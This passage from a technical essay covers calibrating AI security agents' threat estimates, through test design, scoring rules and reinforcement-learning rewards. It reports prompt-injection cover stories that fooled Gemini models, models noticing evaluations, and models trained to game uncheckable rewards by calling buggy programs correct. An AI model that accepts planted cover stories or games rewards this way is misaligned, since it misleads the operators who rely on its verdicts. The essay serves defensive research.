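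One likely reason for the difference is that the typical case varies by task. Every report on a threat-sharing platform describes something an analyst thought worth sharing, so the model only has to judge how serious it is. Most alerts in a security queue are harmless, and the model's job is to clear them. A doctor who reports fraud seems credible until someone mentions a grudge. If a model starts by assuming that each case is typical and adjusts too little for the evidence, it will overstate threats on some tasks and understate them on others.

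These studies used different models and different references, so comparing them can't prove that the task caused the difference. Changes within a single model are better evidence. The sentence about a grudge changed Gemma's answers completely. Tsegai and colleagues changed the procedure for GPT-4.1. They had one copy of the model propose a verdict, another challenge it and a third decide, and they allowed an alert to be dismissed only after a thorough search or with positive evidence that it was harmless. The share of attack alerts it missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, with about 12 false alarms.

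Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. All 13 were more inclined to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests than when it stressed answering directly. For a model with a typical ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones (d′ = 2.4), the average change in threshold would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. The prompts had a much smaller and less consistent effect on that ability. The researchers tested the three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models.

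A claim that a model "inflates threats" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and the instructions. The forecasts in Payne's study also support this, since one model overestimated its opponents, another underestimated them and a third did both about equally.

### Designing a better test

A good test needs pairs of cases that differ only in the fact that decides the answer. For the agent guarding the company's network, both cases in a pair could begin with the administrator's account logging in late at night and opening the same personnel files. In the harmless version, the personnel department has asked the administrator to check those files. In the hostile version, the department has asked for different files, and an intruder is using the account. If the agent raises an alarm in both versions, it is responding to the time of the login and the files opened, and ignoring the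 request.

The questionnaire that Lyu and colleagues studied adds a useful third kind of case, the ambiguous one. Its fifteen stories are split evenly among deliberate acts, accidents and ambiguous events. A login might be ambiguous, for example, because the request system was down that night. The right answer for such a case is a probability, which the test's designers can calculate if they generated the cases themselves.

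*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) tests whether agents report hidden instructions by pairing harmful and harmless versions of a scenario. In one task, an agent counting stock finds a concealed message. The harmless version tells it to report the number it has checked, and the harmful version tells it to report an inflated one. The other details of a harmless version also need to be harmless. For example, if executives are hiding the fact that they dump clean water, their secrecy is a reason to doubt that the water is clean.

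#### Realistic base rates and quiet periods

If half the cases in a test are attacks, a model that starts from a 50% chance of attack will look calibrated, but it will flood a real company with false alarms. The test should either use a realistic mixture or tell the model the real base rate and put each case in a separate conversation, so that earlier cases can't shift its estimate of the rate. The second option needs far fewer cases, because a realistic mixture with 200 attacks at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would require 199,800 harmless logins.

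A model that is told the base rate may still misuse it. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that three models adjusted too little to a stated base rate before chatbot training, and that two of them adjusted too much after it. Researchers should therefore try several base rates and check that the model's answers change by the right amount.

Some test episodes should contain no threat, and OpenSec had no such episodes. When judging ordinary events, models may show bias that they don't show when the danger is obvious. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how eleven models prioritized emergency calls, using fifteen pairs of scenarios designed to expose bias by religious appearance, gender or race. Bias was close to zero in six pairs, all of which described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and the whole spread of bias came from the other nine.

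Measuring false alarms requires many episodes that contain no threat. If an agent handles 1,000 harmless logins without a false alarm, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If 1 in 1,000 logins were an attack, that rate would produce about three false alarms for every attack.

#### Separating alarming words from evidence

A security product might label the same login "unusual sign-in" or "CRITICAL: suspected intrusion". A test can combine each label with weak and strong evidence, giving four versions of every case.

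| Example of stated probabilities | "Unusual sign-in" | "CRITICAL: suspected intrusion" |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak evidence** | 2% | 17% |
| **Strong evidence** | 17% | 67% |

In this invented example, the alarming label multiplies the model's estimated odds of an attack by about ten, as much as the strong evidence does. That isn't a mistake if the product uses "CRITICAL" only for logins that really are more dangerous, because the label is then evidence that the model should consider. The test therefore has to assign the labels at random and tell the model that they carry no information.

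#### Probabilities before actions

The agent should state the probability of an attack before it chooses an action, because otherwise it may pick a number that justifies what it has already done. Researchers can then compare the stated probability with the reference probability to measure how much the agent overstates the threat, and compare its action with the stated probability to find the threshold at which it acts. They should also run some cases without asking for a probability, in case the question itself makes the agent more careful.

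A model may also behave differently if it notices that it's being tested. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, about sabotage of AI research, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. In January 2026, Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic by using specific names and places, cutting language that hinted at a lack of oversight, and making opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and introducing them later. Tests of threat inflation also need to be realistic, because a model that suspects a test might reasonably expect an attack.

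### Scoring three models

Suppose three models each judge 100 hostile and 100 harmless logins, and are told that half are hostile. All three distinguish the two kinds equally well, with a d′ of 1.8. Model A reports twice the correct odds of an attack and raises an alarm when its reported probability is above 50%. Model B reports half the correct odds and uses the same threshold. Model C reports accurate probabilities, but its operator has said that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so it raises an alarm above 33%.

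| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 100 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| False alarms, of 100 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average stated probability | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| Signed error | +9 points | −9 points | 0 |

A and B have opposite biases but the same accuracy, calibration error and Brier score, because these measures don't depend on the direction of a mistake. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found real models whose differences in sensitivity and bias didn't show up in calibration measures alone.

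Comparing the numbers of false alarms and misses distinguishes A from B, but not A from C. To tell A from C, engineers need the stated probabilities, which show that A overestimates the threat while C is following instructions. Engineers should correct A's probabilities and leave C's unchanged. If they lowered both models' alarm rates equally, C would no longer weigh false alarms against misses as its operator had chosen.

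The tie in accuracy also disappears when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 logins were attacks, and A and B each flagged the same shares of attacks and harmless logins as before, A would catch 90 attacks and raise 29,970 false alarms, while B would catch 70 and raise 9,990. A's accuracy would be about 70% and B's about 90%.

For rare threats, researchers should report how many times too high a model's odds are, as well as the error in percentage points. Doubling the odds of an attack that has a 0.1% chance adds only 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss in an average, but it has about the same effect as lowering an alarm threshold from 1% to 0.5%.

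## Training for calibrated threat judgement

If tests show that an agent overstates or misses threats, its engineers can try to correct this with more training. The usual method for models that reason step by step is reinforcement learning with an automatic check. The model earns 1 point when its answer matches the known correct answer and 0 when it doesn't. On a login with a 4.8% chance of being an attack, answering "harmless" earns 0.952 points on average and answering "attack" earns 0.048, so the agent learns to say "harmless" every time. The reward is the same whether the agent claims to be 60% or 100% sure, so it doesn't train the agent to report its confidence accurately.

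Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, found this result with real security alerts. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 388,336 alerts that analysts had labelled malicious or benign. Training that ended with this kind of reward raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 83%. But because the model reached a verdict in its reasoning before writing it down, it gave the verdict word a probability close to 100% whether the verdict was right or wrong.

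### Paying for an honest probability

Engineers can instead reward the agent with a proper scoring rule, which is a score that is best on average when the agent states the true probability. The Brier score is one, but some sensible-looking scores are not. Suppose engineers penalise the plain gap between the stated probability c and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless login). If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

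p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + c(1 − 2p)

If training penalises an agent by the absolute gap between its stated probability and the outcome, the agent minimises its expected penalty by stating 0% whenever the true probability of a threat is below 50%. It would therefore learn to say 0% about a login with a 4.8% chance of being malicious. The Brier score removes this incentive to exaggerate by squaring the gap. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, is also proper, meaning that the agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

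Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the usual reward with the Brier score. Their model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)²

An answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

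Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and claiming 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model's accuracy fell almost to zero when this term was left out. Doubling the weight of the squared error also did harm on some sets of questions, cutting accuracy on the hardest questions in one set from 20% to 10%. A login agent can avoid the problem of deliberate wrong answers by reporting the probability of an attack directly, because it then gives no separate answer.

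Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on those questions and six other sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
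| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and barely reduced accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, the calibration error still averaged 21 percentage points, though the ordinary reward had made calibration worse than no training at all. A company whose attackers keep changing their methods should expect results closer to those on the unfamiliar questions.

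### Later improvements

Since then, the best results have narrowed the gap on unfamiliar questions but not closed it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also had models state how confident they were in their reasoning, and penalised high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. After training on mathematics, two models had calibration errors of 0.16 and 0.17 on other subjects, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for the method of Damani and colleagues, and accuracy rose slightly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, found that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics was about as well calibrated on a factual quiz as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

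None of these tests involved threats. The nearest result is in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), where Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim trained a model on news articles to predict sharp rises in an index of supply disruptions, using the log score as the reward. Only 10.4% of the test cases were disruptions, and training cut the calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053. Of the tenth of cases the model rated most likely, 35% were disruptions, compared with 9% for GPT-5. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar fall in calibration error, from 0.142 to 0.029. These results are encouraging for uncommon events, but the supply disruptions were still about a hundred times as common as attacks in the login example, and nobody was trying to hide them.

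Even with a proper score, the training algorithm can make an agent's estimates less accurate. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an agent's estimates of the chance that one kind of login is an attack vary between 4% and 6%, and 5 in 100 of these logins are attacks. The log scores of those estimates differ about 19 times as much after an attack as after a harmless login, which lets 5 attacks balance 95 harmless logins. Dividing by the spread gives every login equal weight, so the harmless logins outweigh the attacks and the estimate falls.

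Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In a simulation, their model learned to give the lowest available probability to every event with a true chance below 50%. The calibration error was 0.24 in the simulation and 0.29 for a language model that predicted the results of biology experiments. Removing the division reduced these errors to 0.002 and 0.036. An agent trained with the division could learn to dismiss every threat with a probability below 50%.

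### Making small probabilities matter

Even without that fault, the reward may give an agent little incentive to state small probabilities accurately. The table shows the expected loss from misstating a probability. The log score uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat.

| True probability | Stated probability | Loss in Brier score | Loss in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
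| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |

If an agent's alarm threshold is 0.5% and it estimates a 1% threat at 0.1%, it will fail to raise an alarm when it should. The Brier score penalises this error only a hundredth as much as estimating 59% when the truth is 50%, while the log score penalises the two errors about equally. The Brier score also penalises a tenfold overstatement of a 1% threat 100 times as much as a tenfold understatement, so a partly trained agent may drift towards missing threats. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight about the rare events would improve the average Brier score only from 0.149 to 0.125.

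The log score has a different weakness. An agent that reports a 0% chance of attack just before a real one loses infinitely many points, so engineers have to set a lowest probability that it can report. Tan and colleagues suggest a floor of about 0.5% for one reward that combines the log score with correctness. That floor is reasonable for quiz questions, but it is five times the base rate of attacks in the login example.

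The model must also use small numbers for unlikely threats. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and found that all its stated confidences were multiples of 10%. An agent limited to those values can't report a 1% threat. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a separate reward for using a wider range of values.

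Engineers can also design a score around the thresholds that matter. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) explains that a proper score is a weighted average of the losses that the stated probabilities would cause at every possible threshold. The ordinary Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so thresholds below 2% get only 2% of the weight. A company with a 1% alarm threshold could instead put most of the weight between 0.2% and 2%. Tan and colleagues prove that rewards built this way still favour honest confidence and correct answers, as long as every threshold has some weight.

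When an agent can choose among several responses, the score needs extra weight near each probability at which the best response changes. In the earlier example, those probabilities were about 0.3%, 10% and 50%. If the score covered only thresholds below 2%, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a 20% chance of attack from a 90% chance, even though that difference determined whether it was better to lock the account or cut off the file server.

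*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) found that ranking models by a Brier score limited to relevant thresholds gave much the same order as ranking them by practical benefit at a 5% threshold. This finding is about comparing finished models in settings such as medicine, so it doesn't show that training a threat-detection agent with such a score would work.

### Correcting for the real base rate

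Engineers often train on a balanced set, half attacks and half harmless logins, because a realistic set would contain too few attacks to learn from. The agent then learns a base rate of 50%, but they can correct its probabilities afterwards:

real odds = stated odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

In a balanced set, the odds that a login is an attack are 1. If 1 login in 1,000 is an attack in real use, the odds there are 1/999. An agent's estimate of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, so the corrected odds are 9/999 and the corrected probability is about 0.9%.

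The formula corrects for attacks becoming rarer, but it assumes that real attacks produce each kind of evidence as often as the attacks in training did, and that the same is true of harmless logins. If harmless logins at this company produce the suspicious evidence three times as often as those in the training set, the right answer is 0.3% instead of 0.9%. The formula also doesn't correct for attackers changing their methods.

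The correction also requires great precision near 100%. To reach a corrected probability of 10%, the agent has to report 99.1%, and to reach 50% it has to report 99.9%. If it reports only whole percentages, 99% is corrected to 9% and 100% stays at 100%, with no possible values in between. The correction should therefore work better on an unrounded score from inside the model than on a percentage it writes.

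### Costs inside or outside the model

Engineers can train the agent to report a probability and apply the alarm threshold in ordinary code. Alternatively, they can let the agent choose the action and put unequal penalties for misses and false alarms in its reward. With no reward or penalty for correct decisions, the penalties teach these policies:

| Penalty for a miss | Penalty for a false alarm | Agent learns to raise an alarm | The 4.8% login |
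|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | above 91% | Stay quiet |
| 1 | 1 | above 50% | Stay quiet |
| 10 | 1 | above 9% | Stay quiet |
| 100 | 1 | above 1% | Raise an alarm |
| 1 | 0 | always | Raise an alarm |
| 0 | 1 | never | Stay quiet |

An agent penalized only for misses can ignore the evidence and avoid every penalty by always raising an alarm, while one penalized only for false alarms can do so by never raising one. OpenSec created a milder version of the first problem by capping the penalties for wrong containment.

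Points for correct decisions change the threshold too. Canale trained a small model to close security alerts or send them to an analyst. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to the analyst and nothing for sending a false alarm. Closing an alert therefore paid better whenever

(1 − p) − p > 0.5p

or when p was below 40%. To lower that threshold to 1%, the penalty for closing an attack would have to be 98.5 points.

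After this training, the model did worse on kinds of attack it hadn't seen. It wrongly closed 36% of those attack alerts before training and between 43% and 86% after each of six training runs. Raising the penalty to 5 points should have lowered the threshold to about 15%, but the model still closed 43% and 70% in two runs, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty. Canale attributes this partly to GRPO's division by the spread. When each of the model's answers to an attack alert is either a closure or a referral, this division means a 5-point penalty affects training no more than a 1-point penalty.

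He and colleagues found the same fault in earlier attempts to train a model to follow a confidence target in its instructions, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They removed the division and shrank the rewards for high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

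They also compared this design with a model trained with Damani and colleagues' method, with a threshold applied in code. At 4 billion parameters, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 1.3 points with the built-in target and 9 points with the threshold in code. But the built-in target scored lower on a measure that also gives credit for answering. At 30 billion parameters, it was better on both measures. Neither design made up for missing knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, both larger models fell short of the target by about 37 points.

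*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites another result in favour of built-in penalties. When penalties were high, models that were each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold. On the other side, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration, and they got good results by separating the two.

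Khanna and colleagues tested an external confidence threshold on real alerts. They trained a second model to read the first model's reasoning and estimate how likely its verdict was to be right, then set the threshold so that 98% of the alerts the system closed would be benign. In the test week, the system could automatically close 65% of benign alerts, compared with 22% for a model that gave verdicts without reasoning. However, only 90.8% of the alerts it closed were benign, so the share that were real threats was more than four times the planned 2%. The published scores also imply that about 60% of the alerts were malicious, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the system performs when threats are rare.

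For threat detection, an outside threshold is usually better than penalties in the reward. A company can change the threshold immediately when a miss becomes more harmful, and can check whether a mistake came from the probability or the threshold. With penalties in the reward, the company may have to retrain the agent, and it can't easily separate these two sources of error. But the company has to keep checking an outside threshold against recent cases, as the test week showed.

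### Training an agent to ask

An agent can also learn to ask a person when it is unsure, if its reward includes a suitable penalty for asking. Suppose the penalty is 100 for ignoring an attack, 10 for locking an innocent person's account, and 1 for asking the administrator, which always settles the question. The agent should then ignore a login if the probability of an attack is below 1%, lock the account if it is above 90%, and ask if it is in between.

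If asking carries no penalty, the agent will always ask. If the penalty is more than about 9, the agent will never ask, because either ignoring the login or locking the account will have a lower expected penalty at every probability of a threat. The penalty should account for the reviewer's attention, which runs out if the agent asks too often.

Training doesn't always produce the right balance between answering and abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one experiment in which a model ended up abstaining from every question, and another in which the model ignored the threshold in its instructions. These experiments used questions with known answers, where the task is over once the model says "I don't know". An agent that asks an administrator must then act on the reply, so engineers should reward the final result and not just the decision to ask.

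### Training against opponents

Opponents will look for cases that the agent's training didn't cover. Canale tested this with a second model that wrote text for fields an attacker controls, such as the stated reason for an action. This attacking model saw only whether the defending model closed the alert, and could then try again. Crude commands to ignore instructions had almost never worked. But cover stories, such as a debugger supposedly approved by the operations team for an urgent repair, fooled Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 22% of cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight. They fooled the more capable Gemini 4 in 17% of cases at the first attempt, and three more attempts didn't raise that figure. These figures exclude attacks that the models had already dismissed without any cover story.

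Training cases should include innocent explanations for suspicious activity, such as a repair ticket for an unusual login, and some of those explanations should be true. If every training login with a repair ticket is an attack, the agent will learn that repair tickets are suspicious and lock out people doing repairs. Some harmless cases should also contain planted text that makes them look hostile. The agent should learn that text an intruder could have written proves little, and that it can check the ticket in a system the intruder can't edit.

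Variety in training matters because an agent can learn the quirks of its simulator instead of the signs of an attack. Canale trained a program to recognise malicious software from the raw contents of files. It wrongly flagged only 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% of those built with tools it hadn't seen. Apparently it had learned to recognise the familiar tools' output and treated anything else as suspect. Hand-written detection rules have a similar problem. Rules tuned on 16 kinds of attack caught 85% of those attacks, but only 22% of attacks of ten kinds that Canale added later.

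Engineers should therefore reserve some kinds of attack, some harmless look-alikes and preferably a whole simulator for testing. More training examples can also help. After a second round of training on labelled alerts, without reinforcement learning, Canale's small model wrongly closed 13% of unfamiliar attack alerts, down from 36%.

None of this shows that training against varied opponents produces calibrated probabilities. Canale's trained models stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because all the labelled examples used that figure. The good calibration results come from quizzes, mathematics and forecasting, where no opponent chose the evidence.

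### When nobody learns the right answer

All these methods require data on which cases were attacks. Supply-chain forecasts are easy to score because the index comes out every month whatever the model predicted, but a security team often learns the truth only about the logins it investigates. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes the same limit for an agent that routes messages. Sending a message to one department reveals whether that department was right, but not which other department would have been.

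In the earlier example with a d′ of 2, the agent raised an alarm on 44 of 100 attacks and 1,570 harmless logins out of 100,000. If only 5 of the 56 missed attacks are ever discovered, the records will contain 49 attacks instead of 100. Among logins that raised no alarm, the recorded attack rate will be about one-eleventh of the true rate. An agent retrained on these records will raise fewer alarms on such logins, so the company will discover even fewer attacks.

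Successful defence can also create misleading records, as Israel's mobilisation in May 1973 may have done. If the agent locks an account and the intruder gives up, an analyst may find no damage and record a false alarm. Recording the case as unresolved, with an estimated probability of attack, would be better than forcing a yes or no.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether computer programs were correct. A model could prove that a program had a bug by giving an input on which it failed, but nobody could check the answer "correct", and the model was rewarded for it even when it was wrong. When this guaranteed reward was well above the expected reward for looking for a bug, the model learned to call buggy programs correct. When the expected reward for looking for a bug was three times the guaranteed one, two models called about half of the correct programs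 buggy. In security, the verdict "harmless" is similarly uncheckable. Rewarding an agent for every closed alert that nobody disputes could teach it to dismiss attacks, and setting the reward for confirmed attacks too high could teach it to raise false alarms.

A company can reduce the bias by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the logins that raised no alarm. If it checks 1 in 100 and counts each result 100 times, its estimate of missed attacks will be right on average. But in the example, it would check 984 logins and expect to find only about half an attack. It will learn more by sampling heavily among the logins just below the alarm threshold and lightly elsewhere. It then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a login with a 1 in 4 chance counts four times. Planting known attacks gives faster answers, but only about the kinds of attack the testers thought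 of.
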